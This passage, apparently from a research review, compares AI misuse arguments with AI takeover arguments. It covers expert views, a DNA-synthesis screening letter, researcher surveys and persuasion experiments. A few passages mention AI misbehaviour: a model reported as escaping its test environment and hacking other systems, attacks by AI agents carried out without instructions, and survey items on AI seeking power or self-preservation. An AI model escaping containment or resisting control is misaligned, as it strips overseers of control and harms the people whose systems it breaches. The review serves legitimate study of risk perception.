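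They seem more worried about hacking than before. In February 2024, they and others rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. In April 2025, they wrote that progress in this area tended to favour defenders. By May 2026, they thought that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Kapoor has founded STABL, a non-profit that works to help society adapt to advanced AI and withstand its effects.

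Their main remedy is still to make society more resilient, and they still think restrictions on models are a poor substitute. They don't say what made them more concerned about hacking. It could have been the misuse argument, but better models or actual attacks are at least as likely.

### Opposition to rules on models

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, has criticised warnings about both extinction and misuse. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he thought people were vastly exaggerating the threat of extinction. In late 2023 he took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". His account of it, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, says in its subtitle that AI could help someone carry out a bioweapon attack. He therefore accepted the premise of misuse, at least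 as a possibility, but feared that regulators would stifle innovation and open-source software in the name of safety.

In his statement to the Senate, Ng argued against rules that judge a model's danger by the computation used to train it. He compared AI models to electric motors. A 2-horsepower motor could drive a blender and a 100-horsepower motor an electric car, but either could also run equipment in a laboratory making a bioweapon. He wrote that it makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors. *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law Is Bad* applies the comparison to SB 1047 and credits Narayanan and Kapoor with the idea that safety depends on applications, not models.

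The comparison is helpful up to a point, since computation is a crude measure of danger and a general-purpose model has far more good uses than bad ones. But a model, unlike a motor, might give a bioterrorist knowledge he lacks. Anthropic's planning trial suggests that more capable models may give him more of it.

Ng's language became harsher during the fight over SB 1047. In August 2024 he denounced "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms" in TIME. After the governor vetoed the bill, he complained in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* about people who used "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence" to promote bad laws. He still wanted more research into AI's risks and action against harmful applications.

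Ng doesn't appear to have changed his mind since. gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), a blogger's summary of his views in April, reports that he calls AI-enabled warfare "alarming" but accuses large AI companies of exaggerating danger to block open-source competitors. The companies' commercial interests are a good reason to check their claims carefully, but don't make those claims false. Ng also has a commercial interest, because he runs an investment fund for AI start-ups.

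LeCun has taken a similar position on openness. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, he argued for "the rapid and free exchange" of ideas, code and trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. Meta, his employer at the time, was giving its models away. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that in August 2024 he rebuked supporters of SB 1047, a day after Hinton endorsed it. These are objections to a remedy, and someone could make them while believing that language models give terrorists some help.

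Critics of the premise are easier to find among specialists in biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenges it on the grounds of tacit knowledge. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) questioned headlines suggesting that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach. These doubts don't depend on any view about AGI, so people who expect AGI soon could share them, at least about today's models.

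### A letter about DNA

On 4 June 2026 more than 120 people published an open letter asking American legislators for one of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the first as nonpartisan and the second as leaning conservative.

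Researchers can order strands of synthetic DNA online, and scientists have known for more than twenty years how to reconstruct viruses from them. The letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asks for a law that would require three things of companies that sell such strands, or the machines that make them:

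- They would check whether each order contains a dangerous sequence.
- They would verify that the customer is legitimate.
- They would keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first checks.

Records of orders would be especially useful if an attacker split a dangerous sequence into several harmless-looking orders. Many of the largest suppliers already screen and record orders voluntarily, and suppliers formed a consortium for this purpose in 2009. The signatories wanted Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory before the end of the session, and they supported a bill already before the Senate.

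The letter says that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, but that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed". It describes a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. Support for screening, it says, "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments have recognised the case for it for decades. Fortune's headline about the letter warned that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", which the letter does not say.

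The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The Nobel laureate David Baker, the economist Alex Tabarrok, several former national-security officials and executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience also signed. So did two co-founders of Sentinel Bio, which had helped fund Hong's laboratory trial.

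Kapoor is on the list of signatories. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), also names him among its affiliates who signed. It quotes another signatory, Ben Brooks, who wrote that the letter had brought together "some unusual bedfellows".

Kapoor already favoured screening when he signed, so his signature is not evidence that the misuse argument had converted him. He and Narayanan had recommended screening in April 2025 and again in May 2026, partly because it would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They had also written that it would be "a good outcome" if fear of AI made governments more eager to fix old weaknesses such as poor pandemic prevention.

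Narayanan, Marcus, LeCun and Ng did not sign, and neither did the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype. This is weak evidence that they disagreed, since the organisers may not have asked them, and Narayanan had just co-written an essay recommending the same thing. Screening should also be acceptable by the standard in Ng's Senate statement, because it regulates a biological product rather than the underlying AI technology.

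Other signatories gave AI more weight. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, called screening a practical response to growing risks. She said AI and DNA synthesis together could make misuse meaningfully easier. The letter is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Wormuth's reasons differ considerably from Kapoor's, but they could both sign the letter without agreeing on how much AI adds to the danger.

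The agreement also committed the AI companies to fairly little work. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", surely in part because most of the work would fall on DNA suppliers. Suppliers that already screen may welcome a law that makes their competitors pay for screening too. A signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that such a law would need auditing and real enforcement, which could make it less popular with suppliers.

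The letter does not ask for limits on AI models, which allowed both Amodei and Kapoor to sign it. Amodei's company had added special safeguards to Opus 4 because of the bioweapons risk, while Kapoor had argued weeks before signing against government restrictions on which models companies may release.

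## Surveys of researchers, experts and the public

The essays and signatures of Marcus, Ng and Kapoor are a poor guide to what most researchers think, because all three are prominent and have unusually detailed views. Two large surveys included both misuse and misaligned AI in the same list, and respondents to both seem to have worried more about misuse, though the margin is small or uncertain. The surveys give only indirect evidence on whether the people who doubt AGI are among those who worry about misuse.

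### Eleven scenarios

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of the 2,778 who took part. About half of them, 1,345 people, said how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five caused the most:

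| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two other scenarios were about AI with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe because people did not set its goals correctly. In the other, such systems become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions. Every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents, but neither of these two made the top five, so each drew it from at most 71%. The misuse scenario therefore led each of them by 2 to 43 percentage points. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios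 by extreme concern alone, misuse came fifth and the two wrong-goals scenarios came seventh and tenth.

More researchers therefore worried about misuse than about misaligned AI, but they were more likely to worry about deepfakes than about engineered viruses. As many respondents were concerned about authoritarian rulers as about dangerous groups, and misuse by people who already hold power is the kind that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan stressed.

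These figures don't show why the wrong-goals scenarios ranked lower. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario might deserve concern because it is likely, disastrous, or both. More helpfully, respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was at least 50% for every trait except taking actions to gain power, which is central to Carlsmith's argument. Many researchers apparently doubted this premise, even though they expected AI systems to become much more capable.

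Respondents were much more receptive to another version of the worry. The survey summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system pursuing a badly specified objective will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His argument also relies on a form of instrumental convergence. 54% of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, while 14% said it was not a real problem or not an important one.

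Russell's argument has much in common with the takeover argument, so the scenario rankings do not show that AI researchers dismiss concerns about misaligned AI. But many of them accepted the risk without giving it priority, as Marcus had done with misuse. When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, 31% said it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% said it was less valuable.

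Respondents could also be concerned about AI while thinking that other people's concerns were misinformed. In a separate question, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the researchers' picture of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Unsafe" could refer to misuse, misalignment or both, so the description does little to show which worried them more.

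### Who counts as an AGI sceptic?

Researchers could test the main claim directly by grouping respondents by when they expect AGI, then comparing their worries. If those who expect it very late worry as much as everyone else about engineered viruses, but much less about AI with the wrong goals, that would be good evidence that doubts about AGI weaken the argument about AI's goals but not the one about misuse.

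Sorting people this way is hard because the same researcher might look like a believer in AGI or a sceptic depending on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about every *occupation*, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

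The comparison would still be worth making among people who answered the same question. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave usable answers about tasks and 1,345 rated the scenarios, so at least 281 did both. Grace and colleagues did not report how the two sets of answers were related, but they have put the anonymised data online, so others could check.

### Beliefs that go together

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), looked at how researchers' doubts combine. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Before giving them a passage to read, Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

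Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A person can reasonably agree with both. They might think that the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, that people who say 20% are exaggerating, and that 1% is still enough to worry about.

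Field found that the answers formed two clusters:

- People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off if they behaved badly, and that catastrophic risks were overstated.
- People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

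People in the first cluster reject several premises of the takeover argument together. Persuading them that AI systems might have goals would not be enough, because they would still expect people to be able to turn the systems off. The misuse argument avoids both disagreements, so if any group that rejects takeover scenarios is especially open to it, it should be this one.

But people in this cluster also tended to say that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, a statement that covers misuse as well as takeover. They may have been thinking only of takeover. Field drew the nine statements from objections researchers had raised in interviews about existential risk, and none mentions misuse. Or they may distrust predictions of AI catastrophe in general, in which case they would probably resist a warning about bioweapons too. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but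 the misuse argument would be much more persuasive to them if the first is right.

The strength of the correlations within each cluster also matters. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If 70% of an audience accept each of two premises, 49% accept both when the premises are unrelated, about 54% when the correlation is 0.25, and 70% when it is perfect. Some of Field's links are stronger than the minimum, but if links are near it, an argument with fewer premises would keep most of its advantage.

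Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the resistance to takeover arguments. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and the least concerned people tended to know the least about such ideas. Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That could help, but concern may also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about the subject are more likely to read about it. The misuse argument needs less explanation because most people are already familiar with terrorism.

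### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the project. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

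The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These are some of the average estimates:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
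| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate misuse, and "AI misalignment" is a separate category. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with both, since it covers abilities such as deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong there or under weapons. The study therefore only partly separates the two arguments, and people making either one could cite its estimate for "Dangerous capabilities", which is one of the two highest.

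Misuse leads misalignment by only about four percentage points, and the estimate for misalignment falls within the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%). Different groups of experts also rated the two risks, because experts gave estimates only for risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. If weapons specialists are more pessimistic about weapons than alignment specialists are about alignment, misuse could rank higher without anyone having compared the two.

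The definition of a catastrophe probably also favours misuse, because it covers more than $100 billion in financial losses as well as more than a million deaths. A wave of ransomware might reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of AI-assisted mass murder. The category also includes autonomous weapons that states use in war, which have little to do with chatbots helping novices. The experts even gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, the estimates for AI by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

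In the panel's one direct comparison, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and misalignment was outside the top five, so it can't have got more than that. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Misuse was therefore the panel's most common major worry, but nearly three-quarters left it out of their top three.

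Saeri and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe for some risks, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical cases. Cybercrime, by contrast, has a historical record. This fits the idea that misuse arguments rest on less disputed premises, though this explanation suits hacking better than engineered pandemics.

### Why the answers depend on the question

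Open-ended questions can produce very different results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for University College London. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and only 3% prioritized existential risks.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is compatible with the AI Impacts results. In 2023 the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. A person could believe that and still write "job losses" when allowed only one answer. The 3% doesn't measure how many people accept the takeover argument, since somebody might fear extinction from an engineered virus. It also doesn't measure how many people put misuse first.

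O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers are much more "normal" than public debate suggests. They want policymakers to work on risks that already clearly concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Policymakers who followed that advice would favour work on deepfake fraud, but they might set aside AI-assisted bioterrorism along with AI takeover.

Fixed lists have the opposite problem, because they remind people of dangers they might not have thought of. They also let respondents rate many dangers as extremely concerning. The 73% in the AI Impacts survey is therefore evidence that most researchers take misuse seriously when somebody mentions it, but not that as many would have raised it themselves.

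Even small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results on the forum LessWrong, compares two versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% for the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.

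The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and medians tend to jump between round numbers, but the mean also rose, from 16.2% to 19.4%. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. If so, specific examples in surveys could also inflate worries about misuse. The result might have been lower if the scenario had mentioned only "powerful tools" rather than something as vivid as "engineered viruses".

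The way a question is asked can change answers enormously when people have little idea what number to give. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Such people may have an opinion about whether AI is dangerous, but they evidently don't have a stable probability in mind.

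### Who answers

Most people invited to take these surveys don't respond. The response rate was 15% for the AI Impacts survey and 10% for Field's. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for only part of their panel, and 20% of the people in that part completed the survey. If the researchers who didn't respond to the AI Impacts survey were only half as likely to worry about misuse as those who did, the share of all invited researchers who worry about it would be about 42%, not 73%.

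There is no sign of a bias that large. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and checked public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. Women, people in industry and researchers with many citations were less likely to respond, but this seems to have had little effect on the main results. Only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so they were not mostly enthusiasts. Field's sample is more vulnerable to bias because it is small and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

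Self-selection can be much worse among people who choose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience a similar question about extinction. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in 2023. A talk on whether AI will kill everyone is likely to attract people who think it might, though the wording and date of the two surveys also differed.

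Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its absolute figures, because whatever makes respondents unusually worried about AI should raise their concern about both misuse and misalignment. If anything, surveys about the future of AI probably attract people who worry about losing control of it, which would make the lead for misuse look smaller than it is. This reasoning applies less well to the MIT and Queensland study, because different groups of specialists estimated the probabilities of different risks.

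All these surveys also predate the attacks that AI agents carried out without instructions in the summer of 2026, so more researchers may now worry about loss of control.

### The public and legislators

The public and AI researchers are similarly concerned about some risks. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered American voters in July 2023, about 80% considered AI misinformation an important concern, compared with 86% of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues also compare the 68% of voters concerned about mass unemployment with the 47% of researchers concerned about near-total automation leaving most people economically powerless. The questions describe different outcomes, so the gap may be due more to wording than to expertise.

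O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the public saw AI's benefits differently but assessed and ranked its risks similarly, although the team had expected the two groups to differ markedly. This weakens the suspicion that ordinary people worry about AI only because they don't understand it. The finding is less informative about weapons, since two groups can rank everyday risks similarly and still disagree about whether a chatbot could help somebody make a virus. Virologists and biodefence specialists may also disagree with AI researchers about this, and a survey of AI researchers gives the specialists' views little weight.

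None of these surveys sampled legislators as a group. The MIT and Queensland panel included people working in government, but its main results combine their answers with those of academics, companies and campaigners. Policy advisers who know enough about AI risk to qualify for an expert panel are also unlikely to be typical of legislators. A useful survey of legislators would describe both arguments in equally concrete terms, ask when (if ever) they expect AGI, and then ask which measures they would support, because that is more likely to affect the law than how worried they are.

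## Experiments on how readers respond to risk arguments

Few studies have shown people an argument about AI risk and measured its effect. None appears to have compared misuse and takeover arguments among people who doubt AGI, but a few come close enough to be useful.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling in 2024, with about 570 Americans in all and 500 in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten came from AI Impacts' own list, which includes "catastrophic tools" and the four-step takeover argument. The pollsters presented the eleventh, a control,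 as another argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time. Some of the changes were probably accidental, since answers changed most when people used a slider, and it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

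The three arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. One was "catastrophic tools". Another was that people who agree today about what is good might use much greater power from AI to choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The third was that AI might make events move too fast for people to control. Arguments about new agents, including the takeover argument, came next.

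We would expect this order if misuse arguments persuade more people than takeover arguments do. But AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and only about 45 people read each argument. At the average rates, nine would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so a few different answers could have reordered the list. The ratings are no more reassuring, because participants rated the music argument third most compelling of the eleven. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of doom from 26% to zero.

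The question's wording was a problem that a bigger sample would not have fixed. The question asked people to suppose that humanity develops very advanced AI, so AGI sceptics could answer without giving up their scepticism. It also counted only extinction and disempowerment, while the misuse argument is most convincing about smaller disasters.

### When readers also see the other side

In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose answers it reports, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't move. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 times. Estimates tended to rise in later rounds, which didn't include the counterarguments, so the pollsters concluded that the counterarguments had probably caused the drop in the first round. They didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so other explanations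 are possible.

If they are right, how well an argument persuades readers who see nothing else may poorly predict how well it does in politics. A minister who hears that chatbots could help bioterrorists will probably soon hear from a biologist about the tacit knowledge needed to make a weapon.

Counterarguments may weaken a risk argument less when somebody answers them. At the Harvard event described earlier, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk in favour of the takeover argument, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with a moderator who raised objections. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 29 of the 89 people who answered both surveys raised their estimates of the risk and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered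 them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

The study had no control group, the audience was unusually worried before the talk, and Soares co-wrote the paper, so the result doesn't show how the talk would affect other people. But it is some evidence that takeover arguments can persuade people who haven't spent years thinking about them.

### What AI researchers found convincing

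In an early pilot study of what persuades AI researchers, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns showed the same eight talks and essays to about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

*More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first on all three measures. A talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last overall. Participants often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

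These complaints suggest an audience that might prefer the misuse argument. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, but the study didn't, because none of its eight items was mainly about misuse. Readers can also like a text without being persuaded by it. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the study suggested that Steinhardt's posts were easy to accept because they barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about existential risk, and guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. The misuse argument might also be easy to accept because its conclusion is smaller.

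Field's survey did measure changes in belief. He randomly assigned each expert one of four texts:

- Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, about AI systems with the wrong goals.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that focuses on technologies other than AI.
- Part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future.
- A WIRED article, *A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI*.

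The experts rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Field found a slight trend towards more concern, but no statistically significant difference between the texts. Readers thought Russell's text was the most plausible and convincing.

This result is weak evidence that misuse texts persuade no better than texts about superhuman AI. Field used the WIRED article as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The article describes a way to *prevent* malicious use, which might reassure readers as easily as worry them. Joy's essay is arguably closer to a misuse argument, because "catastrophic tools" is about dangerous technologies other than AI.

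The test was also too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Given how much their answers varied beforehand, a comparison of two texts had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one point or more on the five-point scale, and few short readings change an expert's mind that much.

The experts' comments may be more informative than their scores. Field quotes some who objected to predictions that simply extended a trend. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually become impossibly small. This objection is a good reason to distrust some forecasts of AGI, but not claims about what an existing model can do for an attacker. It also applies to predictions that the *next* model will help novices make a virus.

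### Does one worry crowd out another?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

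The researchers showed one group five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

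| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently make immediate harm seem less serious. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

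The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for multiple tests, and the fall then just missed statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, found no such fall, and its results don't fit well with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. If headlines about existential risk distract individual readers at all, the effect is probably small.

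*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the study to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because five headlines can't show what happens to a government's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the study counts against distraction among individuals but leaves open the question of distraction in funding and regulatory attention.

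Hoes and Gilardi tested how distant threats affect concern about familiar ones, not whether misuse stories reduce concern about loss of control. That reverse effect could be quite different. People have seen deepfakes and heard of layoffs, so a headline about extinction is unlikely to make them forget either. Far fewer have settled views about loss of control, and unsettled views may be easier to push aside.

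Misuse and takeover also compete more directly than extinction and biased algorithms do, because both are ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A reader who learns about AI-assisted bioterrorism may decide that terrorists are the real danger and that an AI takeover is far-fetched. Or they may decide that AI is more powerful than they had thought and worry more about both. The experiment gives little reason to favour either guess, since its "immediate" harms were things like bias, misinformation and job losses.

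If people who saw headlines about immediate harms became less worried about existential ones, that would be weak evidence that worry about concrete dangers can displace worry about speculative ones. The published article concentrates on whether headlines about existential risks reduce worry about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi have put their data online, so others could check for the reverse effect.

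### Messages for voters

Campaigners have also tested messages, because they want people to sign petitions. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person saw fifteen random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

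This may be the closest anyone has come to directly comparing the two arguments, and the theme nearer to misuse did better. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who may be hard to reach with other warnings about AI. But the method measures which messages people prefer, not whether a message changed anyone's mind. Someone who already feared nuclear war could pick the weapons message without learning anything new about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised the weapons messages' scores.

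*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a randomised British study of 3,467 adults by Social Change Lab from March 2026. On an index of how willing people were to act after reading about a harm, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores show that warning of extinction is a poor way to recruit protesters, but not that people found extinction implausible, since a person could believe in the danger and see no point in acting.

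Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members reacted continuously to a script about AI risk. In July 2026, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. After hearing about it, they no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

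Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the incident made catastrophe believable to conservatives even though the argument kept all its premises. It gave them evidence for one of the premises sceptics find hardest to accept, that AI systems will do harmful things nobody asked for. If larger tests confirm this, the misuse argument's advantage may depend on people having heard of few such incidents.

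The July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for these policies may not have depended on convincing people about catastrophic risk.

### Messages for officials

Experiments on legislators are rarer. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They randomly varied the rest of the message. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, some received expert information, and some received only a description of the organisation that sent the email.

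Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by about as much. Whether the message was about economic competition or social harm made no difference. Engagement meant clicking a link, signing up for the webinar or attending it, so the experiment measured curiosity rather than agreement. It also took place before ChatGPT, and none of the messages was about bioweapons or AI takeover.

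More recent evidence on takeover arguments comes from meetings with lawmakers in Britain rather than from an experiment. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings, which García Martínez held for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers publicly backed a campaign statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most advanced systems need regulation. People had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded.

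Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more open to it than their colleagues, and nobody briefed a similar group on misuse for comparison. But the result does show that politicians will put their names to warnings about AI that don't concern misuse. It also shows how much the audience matters. García Martínez opened with a list of eminent people who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and thought this essential. A similar appeal failed with Engagious's conservatives, and an argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. However, that argument mentioned estimates of around 5%, and one commenter suggested that this simply lowered the estimates of people who had started higher.

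Many of the lawmakers doubted AI's abilities for a less philosophical reason than the AGI sceptics. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. Someone who believes that should find it as hard to imagine a chatbot helping with a bioweapon as taking over the world.

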